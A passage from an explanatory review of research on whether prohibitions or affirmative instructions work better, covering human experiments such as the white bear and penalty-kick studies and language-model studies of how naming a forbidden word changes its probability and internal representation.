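*An Examination of Ironic Effects in Air-Pistol Shooting under Pressure* (2019) used a better forbidden area, one quarter of a target, so hits there could be compared with hits in the other quarters. Gorgulu asked 57 experienced shooters to aim for the centre and avoid that quarter. They fired 30 shots under little pressure and 30 with £150 on offer to the highest scorer. Under pressure they hit the centre less and the forbidden quarter more, with no significant change in the other quarters. Ordinary shakiness should have scattered the extra misses more evenly. But this study also had no affirmative condition, and Gorgulu says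 its main limitation is that it can't separate the effect of anxiety from that of the negative wording.

Other people make the opposite mistake. De la Peña, Murray and Janelle (2008), in *Implicit overcompensation*, proposed that a golfer who hears "don't leave it short" infers that too long is safer than too short. Golfers given that instruction putted significantly farther under load. Load also made people overshoot more often in the 1998 experiment, where they were told not to. These two results alone could mean that distracted golfers hit the ball harder whatever the instruction.

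Gorgulu describes a driving study by Malhotra and colleagues that did vary the wording. Drivers on an unfamiliar side of the road who were told not to drift towards the centre line kept farther from it than drivers given a neutral instruction. The prohibition prevented the forbidden act, though overcorrecting in a narrow lane can also be dangerous.

In *Aging and the prevalence of 'ironic' action errors under avoidant instruction*, Potter and Grealy (2019) measured both kinds of error in 64 older and 39 younger adults. Participants used a mouse to trace an invisible straight line between two dots. In one block they were told to move in a straight line, and in the others they were told not to move to the left or not to move to the right. A movement counted as an error if it strayed at least 5% more than the person's average in the straight-line block.

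Averaged across the two age groups, 26% of movements under the prohibitions strayed in the forbidden direction (ironic errors) and 38% strayed the other way (overcompensation). When people also had to remember a seven-digit number, the figures were 31% and 33%. Remembering the number increased ironic errors, as Wegner's theory predicts, but it reduced overcompensation by about as much, and accurate movements stayed at 36%. Only five of the 103 participants made mainly ironic errors both with and without the number to remember.

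In the straight-line block, people were told what to do, but the study used that block to set each person's threshold for counting an error. Ordinary variation would push some movements past the threshold whatever the instruction, so the percentages don't show how many errors the prohibitions caused. Older adults made fewer ironic errors than younger ones. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that a weaker ability to inhibit actions might lead older adults to make more.

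The results were even more lopsided in an earlier version of the task, reported in *Avoidant instructions induce ironic and overcompensatory movement errors* (Russell and Grealy, 2010), where 25% of young participants made ironic errors and 65% overcompensated. Most did not notice that the prohibition had changed how they moved. Adding a second task changed the pattern for more than half of the participants, and a third went from making errors to drawing accurately, perhaps because the second task distracted them from the prohibition.

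## What an affirmative instruction changes for people

People usually do better when an instruction gives them something to do than when it only prohibits something, and the clearest gains come from the substitute action. It is harder to show that leaving out the forbidden act helps by itself, because most experiments that leave it out also add a substitute. The prohibition worked better in two everyday settings, though only one of those studies used both wordings to request the same behaviour.

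### A red Volkswagen

In the white bear experiment, many students tried to avoid thinking about the bear by thinking about whatever was around them. Wegner and colleagues suspected that this habit caused the rebound. A student might think about the light switch, soon run out of thoughts about it, and then try to recall the task, which brought back the bear. Over five minutes, the light switch and other things in the room would become weakly associated with the bear. When the experimenter later asked students to think about the bear, those things would remind them of it.

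If that was right, a student with one fixed substitute thought should form fewer of these associations and show less rebound. Wegner and colleagues tested this with 49 students in three groups. Two groups repeated the original procedure, one thinking of the bear first and the other suppressing it first. The third group also suppressed it first, but was told that if a white bear came to mind, they should "please try to think of a red Volkswagen instead". The table gives the average number of times students reported the bear in each five-minute period.

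| Group | While avoiding the bear | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought of the bear first | 4.13 | 15.47 |
| Avoided it first, no substitute | 9.17 | 34.05 |
| Avoided it first, red Volkswagen | 5.94 | 21.00 |

After the ban ended, students without a substitute reported the bear 18.58 more times than students who had thought of it first. For students given the Volkswagen as a substitute, the excess was 5.53, about 70% less. Removing the mention of the bear can't explain this reduction, because the extra sentence named the bear again. In the four-condition comparison, this experiment measures P − C, the effect of adding a substitute while keeping the prohibition.

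Thinking of the Volkswagen helped less while the ban was in force, which is the period that matters for a standing rule. The fall from 9.17 to 5.94 was not statistically reliable, and Wegner and colleagues had not expected a substitute to make the bear much easier to avoid during the ban. One result also weakens their explanation of the rebound. Students who mentioned the Volkswagen more often should have thought less about the bear afterwards, but they didn't.

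### Plans that replace a habit

In an if-then plan, which psychologists call an *implementation intention*, a person decides in advance what to do when a particular situation arises. *Setting One's Mind on Action* (Gollwitzer, 2015) gives the example of a teacher who wants to stay friendly towards a student who keeps making outrageous requests. The teacher can plan to respond to the next request in a friendly manner, to ignore it, or not to get upset, and only the last of these plans names the forbidden act.

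*Planning what not to eat* (Adriaanse, van Oosten and colleagues, 2011) compared two kinds of if-then plan for changing unhealthy eating habits. A negating plan had the form "if [situation], then not [habitual response]", while a replacement plan substituted another response. Negating plans backfired in both thought and behaviour, compared with replacement plans or an intention without a plan. They were most likely to backfire when the habit was strong, which is also when people most need a plan.

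Comparing the negating plan with a bare intention is more informative about the effect of mentioning the habit, because neither supplies a substitute. Someone who intends to eat fewer crisps presumably already has crisps in mind, so if thinking of them caused all the harm, the intention should have done about as much harm as the plan. Adriaanse and colleagues expected a negating plan to do harm by strengthening the association between the situation and the habit. A person who rehearses "If I am watching television, then I will not eat crisps" is practising linking television with crisps.

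A replacement plan links a different response to the situation that triggers a habit. *Breaking habits with implementation intentions* (2011) reports three experiments on such plans. Without a plan, the habitual response came to mind more readily than the alternative when people met the situation. With a plan, it no longer did. This is evidence that a substitute has an effect of its own, beyond avoiding mention of the habit. It also suggests that the timing of the substitute matters. For someone writing instructions, the closest equivalent would be "When you have several items to present, work them into a sentence", which gives the alternative at the point where a list would normally begin.

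The two kinds of plan require different behaviour, however. Someone who eats an apple and then a bag of crisps has kept the replacement plan and broken the negating one. In *When Planning Is Not Enough*, researchers randomly assigned people to plan either to eat more healthy snacks or to avoid unhealthy ones, and had everyone record both kinds of snack for two days. Without both counts, a plan that only added an apple to the day could look like a success. Replacing a ban on bullet points with an instruction to write paragraphs carries less of this risk, because paragraphs take the place of bullets.

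Gollwitzer adds that negating plans also do worse than plans to ignore the trigger. That would be useful evidence about the effect of mentioning the forbidden reaction, because "I'll ignore her request" doesn't mention it and puts very little in its place. But Gollwitzer cites *Planning what not to eat* for this finding, and its abstract mentions only the replacement plan and the bare intention, not plans to ignore the trigger.

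### Training people to say "no" or "yes"

Psychologists have also tried to weaken stereotypes by having people repeatedly reject them. In an experiment by Kawakami and colleagues, people saw pictures of skinheads paired with words. They pressed a button labelled "NO" when a word, such as "criminal", fitted the stereotype, and one labelled "YES" when it didn't. After 480 trials, a test that had detected the automatic stereotype before the training no longer did. Because the training combined rejecting the stereotype with affirming something else, either part could have produced the change.

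In *When "Just Say No" is not enough*, Gawronski, Deutsch and colleagues (2008) investigated which part of the training was effective, and argue that it was mainly affirming the opposite of the stereotype. Negating the stereotype may even have done harm. In *How Not to Fall for the White Bear*, Wirth, Kunde and Pfister (2019) cite the same experiments as evidence that long practice at negating a stereotype strengthens it.

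Both kinds of training have the same goal and ask people to press a button in response to a pairing, but they differ in much more than wording. People who practise negating a stereotype have to see it on every trial, whereas practising the opposite doesn't require seeing it at all. An instruction that mentions bullet points once involves far less exposure than this repeated negation, so the result is better evidence against repeating a prohibition than against stating it once.

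Negation doesn't always fail, either. *Just say no! (and mean it)* compared two ways of rejecting information that fitted a racial prejudice. Automatic prejudice decreased significantly in people who practised answering "That's wrong", but didn't change significantly in those who practised answering "No". Neither answer supplied an opposite to affirm, and both groups saw the prejudiced information throughout training, so seeing it didn't prevent the improvement. "That's wrong" may have worked better because it gives people a judgement about the information, while "No" only rejects it.

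### The same movement under different wording

The best-controlled comparisons keep the required action the same and change only the wording. Wirth, Pfister and colleagues (2015), in *Pushing the rules*, had people slide a finger across a tablet to a target on the left or right. A chess piece on the screen, a king or a pawn, determined the side. In one trial out of four, people had to slide to the side opposite the usual one.

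Three experiments, each with twenty people, described these rarer trials differently. In one, the screen told people to "break the rule". In another, they had to "invert the rule". In the last, the experimenters presented the opposite arrangement as a separate "Task 2", without mentioning breaking or inverting a rule. The movements were the same in all three, but only the "Task 2" instructions stated directly what to do. The table shows how much worse people did on the rarer trials than on the ordinary ones. The last column gives the area between the finger's path and a straight line, which measures how far the path bent towards the side that the usual rule called for.

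| Instruction | Extra time before moving | Extra time moving | Extra bend (square pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Break the rule" | 40 ms | 43 ms | 14,582 |
| "Invert the rule" | 24 ms | 34 ms | 9,071 |
| "Task 2" | 19 ms | 10 ms | 5,200 |

People given "Task 2" did significantly better than those given "break the rule" on all three measures, but they clearly outperformed those given "invert the rule" only in the time spent moving. The three groups took part in separate experiments, and Wirth and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the predicted direction. Still, since there were only two targets, "invert the rule" also specified where to go, and every group had an alternative. People given "Task 2" had it ready, while the others had to work it out from the rule they were supposed to depart from.

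Results from repeated trials support this reading. When two "Task 2" trials came in a row, the extra difficulty disappeared on the second. People who broke or inverted the rule twice in a row started moving sooner the second time, but their movements were no faster or straighter. Wirth and colleagues concluded that people can't carry out a violation without first activating the original rule, every time.

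The gap between "break" and "invert" has a different cause. Both phrases call for the same reversal of the same rule, yet the finger bent significantly further when people had to "break" it. This suggests that some of the difficulty came from the idea of doing something wrong. None of the three phrases is an ordinary prohibition, but prohibitions also vary in how much they emphasize wrongdoing, so some of the benefit of rewriting one could come from the change in tone.

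#### Practice

Wirth, Kunde and Pfister later asked whether people can get used to a negated rule. They recruited eighty people for each of two experiments. Before every trial, a symbol indicated whether to follow the displayed rule or negate it. People had to negate the rule on a quarter of trials in one half of the session and on three quarters in the other.

Negating a rule slowed people less when they had just negated it on the previous trial. In the first experiment, negation added 90 milliseconds to the movement after an ordinary trial but only 27 after another negated one. In the second, where people sorted photographs of men and women, the extra time fell from 98 milliseconds to nothing. Frequent practice alone didn't help. In the first experiment, negation added 45 milliseconds when it was rare and 72 when it was common. However, the benefit of a recent negation was larger in the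 half of the session where negations were common.

This is the best evidence that the disadvantage of a negation is not fixed. Wirth and colleagues speculate that a student who keeps renewing a plan not to visit Facebook might eventually do about as well as one with a replacement plan. The experiments don't test that, since "recently" meant a few seconds ago and Facebook involves a real temptation. The results apply more naturally to a rule that someone uses continuously, such as a copy-editor's rule to remove bullet points from page after page.

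#### New rules

The people in those experiments used the same rule for about an hour. Baumann and Ruge (2025), in *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules*, looked at rules that people had only just learned. In their first experiment, thirty people went through 36 rounds, each with six new German nouns. A noun's position on the screen corresponded to one of three keys. People later had to press that key if the noun was green, or either of the other two if it was red. Four of the six nouns then came back four times each.

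People responded more slowly to the red nouns, and the gap was no smaller at the fourth appearance than at the first. The colour marked the negative rules in advance, so people could have turned "not the middle key" into "the right key" before they needed it. They seemed to be settling on a substitute of their own, since they switched between the permitted keys less often with each repetition. But this didn't make them as fast as people who had been told directly which key to press.

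But a red noun allowed two keys and a green noun only one, and choosing between two acceptable keys could itself take time. The red rule also made mistakes less likely, because random presses would be right two thirds of the time with red nouns and one third of the time with green ones. People were more accurate with the red nouns. Counting only violations would therefore have made the prohibition look better, while measuring only speed would have made the affirmative rule look better.

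#### Penalty kicks

In *Penalty Shooting and Gaze Behavior* (2006), Bakker and colleagues studied football players trying to shoot past a goalkeeper. When players were told not to shoot within the keeper's reach, they looked at him more and tended to shoot closer to him than when they were told to aim for the open space. Dudschig and colleagues cite later studies by Binsch and others that also found more shots at the keeper when players were trying to avoid him.

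The two instructions have the same goal, since a shot into the open space is out of the keeper's reach. The players' gaze suggests why the instructions differ in effect. People tend to aim where they look, and the prohibition mentions only the keeper, which is the wrong place to look. The affirmative instruction leaves out the keeper and also gives the player a target. Finding out which change matters more would require testing a combined instruction, such as "Don't shoot near the keeper; aim for the open space." This might work just as well as the affirmative instruction if all a player needs is somewhere to look.

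### Signs, resolutions and small children

Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona sometimes take pieces of the fossilised wood. In *Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact* (2006), Cialdini and colleagues tested four signs meant to stop them. Two signs made a request, which conveys what people approve of (an *injunctive norm*), and two described what other visitors do (a *descriptive norm*). Each pair had one negative and one positive sign, worded roughly as follows.

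| | Negative wording | Positive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Please don't remove the wood | Please leave the wood in the park |
| What others do | Many past visitors have removed wood | The vast majority have left it |

The researchers placed marked pieces of wood along the paths and counted how many disappeared. Visitors took the fewest pieces (1.67%) with the prohibition and the most (7.92%) with the sign about past visitors removing wood. The rates for the positively worded signs fell in between.

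The prohibition worked better than the affirmative request, though both asked for the same behaviour. The signs also carried different pictures, which may account for part of the difference. The most and least effective signs both mentioned people removing wood, but the most effective one presented theft as unacceptable and the least effective one presented it as common. Mentioning the act therefore can't always be harmful or always be harmless. Cialdini and colleagues had expected negative wording to draw more attention to a sign's message, making a good message stronger and a bad one worse.

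"Please leave the wood in the park" also differs from most affirmative instructions in this section because it gives visitors nothing new to do. It fails Lindsley's dead-man test, since a dead man could leave the wood where it was. If affirmative wording helps mainly by supplying a substitute, it should have no advantage here, and it had none. A fairer test would have offered visitors something to do with the wood, such as photographing it.

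People seem to succeed more often with New Year's resolutions to do something than with resolutions to avoid something. In *A Large-Scale Experiment on New Year's Resolutions* (2020), Oscarsson and colleagues followed 1,066 people in Sweden for a year. Of those who resolved to start or do something, 58.9% considered themselves successful, compared with 47.1% of those who resolved to avoid or quit something.

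Despite the paper's title, the experiment randomised only how much support people received. People chose their own resolutions, and the researchers sorted these afterwards. Taking up exercise differs from giving up cigarettes in much more than wording, and quitting may be harder. People also judged their own success, and "exercise more" is easier to satisfy than "no sweets", which a single lapse can break. The gap of nearly 12 points is therefore weak evidence that rewriting "stop eating sweets" as "eat fruit every day" would lead someone to eat fewer sweets.

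With young children, the results point the other way. For *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (2001), Kochanska, Coy and Murray observed about a hundred children with their mothers at four ages between 14 and 45 months. The mother asked the child to tidy up toys (the "do" situation) and told the child not to touch some attractive toys within reach (the "don't" situation). At every age, children complied more willingly with "don't" than with "do".

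Children complied more with the prohibition here, but the two requests had little in common. Tidying is dull and takes sustained effort, while leaving a toy alone takes only restraint, and a child can do it while playing with something else. The finding counts against the idea that a child who hears "don't touch" will usually touch. It can't show which wording a parent should use for a given act, because that would require comparing something like "Put the toys in the basket" with "Don't leave the toys on the floor".

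Dudschig and colleagues recommend rewording requests to children, for example by having a teacher say "Stay focused on the black board" instead of "Don't look out of the window". But their evidence comes from the left-or-right key task, in which children had no reason to resist the instruction.

### The mention and the substitute

Of these experiments, the one with the red Volkswagen gives the cleanest estimate of what a substitute adds, because the prohibition stayed the same. The pendulum experiment best tests the effect of removing a prohibition, and leaving it out reduced the forbidden swing. Adding a substitute and removing the prohibition can therefore each help without the other, at least in a laboratory. Neither result transfers easily to a writer with an hour to spend on a page, because the substitute helped reliably only after the prohibition had ended, and the pendulum result came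 from people who were distracted.

In the experiments with two keys or two targets, people always had a substitute action: "not left" meant right, and "invert the rule" meant the other target. They still responded more slowly than they did to a direct statement, by at most about a fifth of a second. That delay must come from the mention, the negation or the work of deriving the answer, rather than from the lack of a substitute.

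The case for giving people a substitute action is stronger for slower behaviour. Replacement plans changed which response came to mind first, and the affirmative sign in the Petrified Forest, which dropped the mention of removing wood but offered nothing to do instead, worked less well than the prohibition. Mentioning the forbidden act seems to do most harm when it repeatedly pairs the act with the situation that triggers it, as a negating plan does, or makes the act look normal, as the sign about past visitors did. "That's wrong" and "Please don't remove the wood" also named or displayed what they were meant to prevent, but they attached disapproval to it, and both worked.

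## What naming a forbidden word does inside a language model

Researchers have to infer from people's errors and delays whether a forbidden act has come to mind, but with a language model they can compare the forbidden word's probability with and without the prohibition. The prohibition usually lowers that probability, though in a minority of prompts it raises it.

The most detailed study of this, Rana's *Semantic Gravity Wells*, at first attributed nearly nine in ten failures to priming. Rana has since corrected the analysis and rerun every experiment, and the share is now about a quarter. Leaving the forbidden word out can only prevent failures caused by naming it, so the correction reduces the share of failures that this advice could prevent.

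### Semantic pressure

Rana's 2,500 fill-in-the-blank prompts include "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___" (bush) and "The chemical symbol for gold is ___" (Au). For each prompt, Rana told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use the natural word and sampled 16 answers, for a total of 40,000.

*Semantic pressure* is Rana's term for the forbidden word's baseline rate, expressed as a probability:

$$P_0 = \sum_{s \in S(X)} P(s \mid \text{prompt without the prohibition}).$$

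*X* is the forbidden word and *S(X)* is the set of its spellings, which differ in capitalization and in whether a space comes first. If a spelling takes several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. $P_1$ is the same quantity as $P_0$, but with the prohibition in place. $P_0 - P_1$ measures the prohibition's net effect, as N − P does in the four-condition comparison.

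The model broke the prohibition more often when the pressure was higher.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana summarises the trend with a logistic curve, an S-shaped formula that always gives a value between 0 and 1:

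$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}.$$

The formula gives an average violation rate of about 6% at a pressure of 0.1, 17% at 0.5 and 39% at 0.9, but individual prompts vary widely.

Even at the highest pressure, the model obeyed the prohibition more than half the time, although the task made this unusually hard. The model had to answer in one word, the prohibition offered no substitute, and many of the questions have no good one. Gold, for example, has only one chemical symbol. A model told not to use bullet points can still write paragraphs, so the 44% is weak evidence of how often a model will break that kind of rule. Rana also tested only one small model.

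### The corrected share of priming

In the first version of the paper, Rana attributed 87.5% of failures to priming, in which the model treats the forbidden word as a cue. The evidence came from *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In those failures, the model gave more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not".

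In the first version, Rana didn't check how often the pattern appeared when the model obeyed. In the revised version, it appeared in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. Since the pattern is slightly more common in successes, it can't explain the failures, and Rana now rejects it as a mechanism. A word like "Paris" may attract more attention than "do not" in any instruction.

The revision relies instead on whether the prohibition raised the word's probability, which it did in 27.2% of 624 failures and 12.8% of 1,876 successes. Rana also fixed other errors, such as counting some spellings more than once and leaving out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a conversation. The first version's other figures are therefore out of date too.

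Rana doesn't compare failure rates with and without priming, but we can work them out from these percentages. The prohibition raised the word's probability in about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, and 170 of those (41%) ended in failure. That is nearly twice the 22% failure rate in the remaining prompts.

Some of the 410 rises may be noise, because Rana counted any increase, however small. Running the same prompt in a different batch typically changed a probability by 0.003, and in the worst case by 0.18.

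### Priming failure and insufficient suppression

Rana calls it a *priming failure* when the prohibition raises the word's probability and the word becomes the model's answer. In an *override failure*, the prohibition lowers the probability by more than 0.1, but the word remains the most likely answer. Override failures are more common.

The two kinds tend to occur at opposite ends of the pressure scale.

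| Semantic pressure | Outcome | Prompts | Average change in the word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Obeyed | 465 | −0.90 |
| 0.8 or more | Broken | 438 | −0.19 |
| Below 0.2 | Obeyed | 942 | −0.02 |
| Below 0.2 | Broken | 62 | +0.41 |

Splitting the prompts by outcome exaggerates the contrast, as Rana acknowledges. If a word starts with a probability below 0.2, it will rarely become the model's top answer unless something raises that probability, so nearly any failure in this group will look like priming. Averaging over successes and failures avoids the problem. Rana doesn't report these averages, but they follow from the table. For high and low pressure respectively, the average change is

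$$\frac{465 \times (-0.90) + 438 \times (-0.19)}{903} \approx -0.56 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{942 \times (-0.02) + 62 \times 0.41}{1004} \approx +0.01.$$

So when the model was very likely to use a word, forbidding it lowered the probability by about 0.56. If a model would answer "Paris" nine times in ten, a prohibition with the average effect would reduce that to about one time in three. Someone who deleted the prohibition to avoid mentioning Paris would lose that reduction unless the replacement instruction was at least as strong.

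When the model was unlikely to use the word, forbidding it did not make it less likely on average, because large increases in a few prompts offset small decreases in most. In 62 of the 1,004 prompts, the forbidden word became the model's top answer. In such cases it would be better not to mention the word. This figure may overstate the danger for other kinds of prohibition, because the forbidden word in this task was also the best answer to the question. Naming it therefore gave a hint to a model that had not found the answer by itself.

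Leaving the word out can therefore help with priming failures, but it does nothing about a strong default. A model that nearly always answers "Paris" will keep doing so unless an instruction is strong enough to change its answer. Rana suggests forbidding a whole category ("Do not mention any cities") or stating what to use instead ("Use only general geographic terms"). Rana expects such wordings to reduce priming failures but not override failures, though the study didn't test any of them.

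Naming the word may also do more harm than the 27% figure captures. In an override failure, the mention may have weakened the prohibition even though the instruction still lowered the word's probability overall. Measuring that effect would require an instruction that rules out the word without bringing it up, which is hard to write.

### The last layers

A model computes each token in a series of stages called *layers*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28, numbered 0 to 27. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, including the instruction, and a *feed-forward network* then processes the result at the current position. Both add to or subtract from a score for every possible next token, and the model converts the final scores into probabilities.

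Rana estimated what the model would have answered if it had stopped after each layer. The forbidden word gained most of its probability in the last few layers, where failures also separated from successes. At layer 27, for the high-pressure prompts, the feed-forward network added 9.7 points to the word's score when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it didn't. Attention subtracted 1.2 points when the model obeyed and 0.8 when it didn't. Together, these differences gave the word about 3.2 more points when the model disobeyed, which would multiply its odds against another word whose score stayed the same by about 24.

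Without the prohibition, these contributions were nearly the same for the prompts that later succeeded and those that later failed. The model's habit therefore doesn't seem to have been stronger at this layer in the high-pressure failures, but the prohibition weakened it less.

To test whether these layers cause the difference, Rana used *activation patching*, which here meant inserting the model's internal state from the run without the prohibition into the run with it, one layer at a time. In layers 0 to 17, the swap changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. The early layers may still have processed the prohibition, because the later layers could get information about it from other positions in the prompt.

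In later layers, the swap raised the forbidden word's probability when the model had obeyed (by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27) and lowered it when the model had disobeyed (by as much as 0.15, at layer 24). When the model disobeyed, then, its state contained more of the forbidden word with the prohibition than without it, as we would expect from priming.

However, that second result comes from an unrepresentative sample. Rana patched 250 prompts, an equal number from each of the five pressure bands. Prompts with a pressure of 0.8 or more account for 70% of all failures but only a fifth of the failures in this sample. The low-pressure prompts, where priming is the typical failure, have twice their normal share.

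### Distracting text after the prohibition

A prohibition often comes long before the text it applies to, with other material in between. Mann and colleagues treated that material as equivalent to the mental load that makes people's suppressed thoughts return. In a typical prompt, they asked for a text about farm animals, added "Do not mention sheep", and continued with a remark about cows and pigs as sources of food. They then measured how likely the model was to produce "sheep" next.

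Mann and colleagues used about 5,000 such prompts and nine openly available models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. The distracting text was up to 1,024 tokens long and was either related to the topic, grammatical filler with little content, or a restatement of what the prompt had already said. They report that the forbidden word rebounded immediately after the prohibition, most strongly with related text and least with restatements. Only GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound.

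The restatements repeated the topic but not the ban, so the result doesn't support Google's advice to repeat constraints at the end of a prompt. The type of distracting text that caused the most rebound also varied between models. Mann and colleagues measured rebound in *bits*, each of which doubles the word's probability. Averaged over all lengths of distracting text, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rebound was 2.83 bits with related text, roughly a sevenfold increase in probability, and 0.31 bits with restatements. But Bloom-560M's rebound was slightly higher with restatements than with related text (4.35 bits against 4.26), and filler with little content had the largest effect on Qwen3-14B.

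The more serious difficulty is that the measure of "rebound" can't separate an effect of the prohibition from an effect of recency. Mann and colleagues compared the word's probability after a given amount of distracting text with its probability after the longest distracting text, when the prohibition was still in the prompt but far back. A positive number means that "sheep" was more likely soon after the prohibition than much later. The same would probably be true after "My neighbour keeps sheep", because models tend to reuse recent words.

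The study also included a matched condition without the prohibition, and the paper defines a score that compares the two conditions. That score would show whether the prohibition backfired, but the paper's rebound figures come from the other measure.

According to the preprint's abstract, rebound intensifies with longer distracting text, but that is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. In all but one combination of model and text type, rebound had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the lengths tested. The exception, GPT-OSS-20B with restatements, showed almost no rebound. Rebound is measured against the longest texts, so it has to end up near zero in any case.

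Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small, were not trained to follow instructions, so there is little reason to expect them to obey "Do not mention sheep". Mann and colleagues also measured probabilities rather than finished answers, and many of those probabilities may have been too small to matter even after a large rebound.

They then looked for the source of the effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by switching off its *attention heads*, the separate units that make up attention in each layer. Typically 15 to 20 of the model's more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound, and the heads that most promoted the forbidden word were in layers 12 to 17 of 32. Rana found the decisive changes much nearer the end of a different model. In that model, replacing the attention output of any single layer changed the word's probability by at most 0.10. Because the models, tasks and measures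 all differed, the two findings don't contradict each other, but they don't point to a common mechanism for priming either.

Mann and colleagues suggest that positive framing ("focus on Y instead of X") might hold up better under distraction, but they leave testing this for future work.

### Avoiding the word but staying close to it

A model can obey an instruction not to mention something and still write about things related to it. Ramnauth and Scassellati give the example of a kitchen described without knives but with cutting boards and chopping. To measure this, they took 17 concepts and 136 contexts, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and added different instructions. One was "Do not mention white bear." Another described the animal without naming it: "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions."

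They recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B named the concept and how close in meaning its answers came to it, on a numerical scale of similarity.

| Instruction | Answers naming the concept | Average similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include the concept | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Do not mention it (named) | 0% | 0.284 |
| Do not mention it (described) | 0% | 0.282 |
| Do not mention something unrelated | 12.3% | 0.299 |

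Both prohibitions apparently eliminated open mentions. But when Ramnauth and Scassellati compared answers to matching prompts, similarity was about 0.012 higher under each prohibition than with no instruction. This increase was statistically significant but small, about a tenth of the increase from asking for the concept. It was largest for a few concepts, including "knife", "password" and "self-harm". A model told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care.

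The zeros need more caution than the drift because of the exclusion, mentioned earlier, of answers that named the concept. The two prohibition rows contain 375 and 380 answers, while the others contain 408. If all the missing answers had named the concept, the true rates would be about 8% and 7%, not far below the 10.0% with no instruction. The paper doesn't explain why this table is missing answers, so the prohibitions could have worked almost perfectly or hardly at all.

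The last row of the table also makes the drift harder to interpret. Telling the model not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers, raised similarity to the original concept more than forbidding the concept did. Compared with that control, forbidding the concept lowered similarity by 0.0115. Adding any prohibition may change the answers in ways that raise the score. The exclusion could also explain part of this difference, because answers that named the concept stayed in the control group and would have raised its average.

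Describing the forbidden idea without using the word itself produced almost the same drift as naming it. This casts some doubt on another of Rana's suggestions, to forbid "Paris" as the word that rhymes with "ferris". A description clear enough to identify the forbidden idea may also prime it. An affirmative instruction can avoid both naming and describing the idea, but Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't test one.

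They also looked inside the model with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from the model's internal numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average probe score for Llama was 0.138 when the concept was absent, 0.553 when a prohibition described it and 0.772 when the prompt asked for it. The scores for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT followed the same order. When the prohibition named the concept, the probes detected it partly because the word was in the prompt. At layer 0, before the model had processed anything, probes that read the positions of the concept's own tokens scored 0.802 for both the request and the prohibition.

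Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that their results don't show the strongest form of the white bear effect, in which forbidding a concept would make it more active than asking for it. They suggest that a model may need to keep some trace of a forbidden concept to check that it is avoiding that concept. If so, finding the concept inside the model could be a sign that the prohibition is working.

### Telling a model not to think about something

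Anthropic has tested the white bear instruction on its own models almost word for word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told nine Claude models to copy out a sentence and either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. The word had no reason to appear in the answer, so Lindsey looked for it in the models' internal activity.

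Lindsey first asked each model to "Tell me about" various things and recorded the pattern of activity distinctive of each thing. The strength of the aquarium pattern while the model copied the sentence then showed how strongly the model was representing aquariums. Lindsey used the patterns for other, unmentioned words as the baseline.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most models still represented it above the baseline when told not to think about it. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this to the difficulty of not thinking about a polar bear when someone tells you not to.

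The comparison fits the newer models less well at the point where they produce a word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had practically no influence on the next token. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still present at that layer. The older models therefore seem more likely to output the word, though this doesn't show that they did.

Lindsey also checked whether the difference between the instructions came only from a nearby positive or negative word. Opus 4.1 received statements such as "There is no such thing as aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", along with their positive versions. The positive and negative statements differed much less than the two commands did, or not at all. Promising a reward or a punishment for thinking about the word had nearly the same effect as the commands. The model was responding to whether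 it was meant to think about the word, and the "not" reduced the word's presence but didn't eliminate it.

In 2026, *internal state control is a general property of llms* repeated the test on 14 openly available models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Under "don't think", the word's trace was near the baseline and often slightly above it, with no clear trend by model size. The models copied the sentence about as accurately under either instruction, so the trace rarely disturbed what they wrote.

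#### The mention by itself

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of mentioning the word. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested that effect in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a prompt that only named the word. They too had Claude models copy an unrelated sentence, but they used a different tool, which lists the words that the model's internal state makes it most likely to output, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" topped the list in several layers.

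With no instruction, the target almost never appeared. Two of their tasks, thinking of something from a category and working out a sum, gave the following results for the other prompts:

- A bare mention put the target on top in most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little.
- "Do not think about X" left the target there about as often as the bare mention did.
- "X is irrelevant to this task" reduced it well below the level of the bare mention, in every model.

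In these two tasks, naming X was enough to bring it up, and forbidding the thought did almost nothing to remove it. The third wording also names X, but it worked much better. The harm from mentioning something seems to depend partly on what the instruction says about it, as it did with the signs in the Petrified Forest.

It isn't clear how far this extends. The replication with open models measured the representations in Lindsey's way, but the same wordings gave no more control than a plain "think" or "don't think". The models in all three studies were also copying a set sentence, so they had little opportunity to use the forbidden word. A model writing freely has that opportunity at every token, and telling it that bullet points are irrelevant might not stop it from using them.

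## Comparisons of affirmative and negative wording in language models

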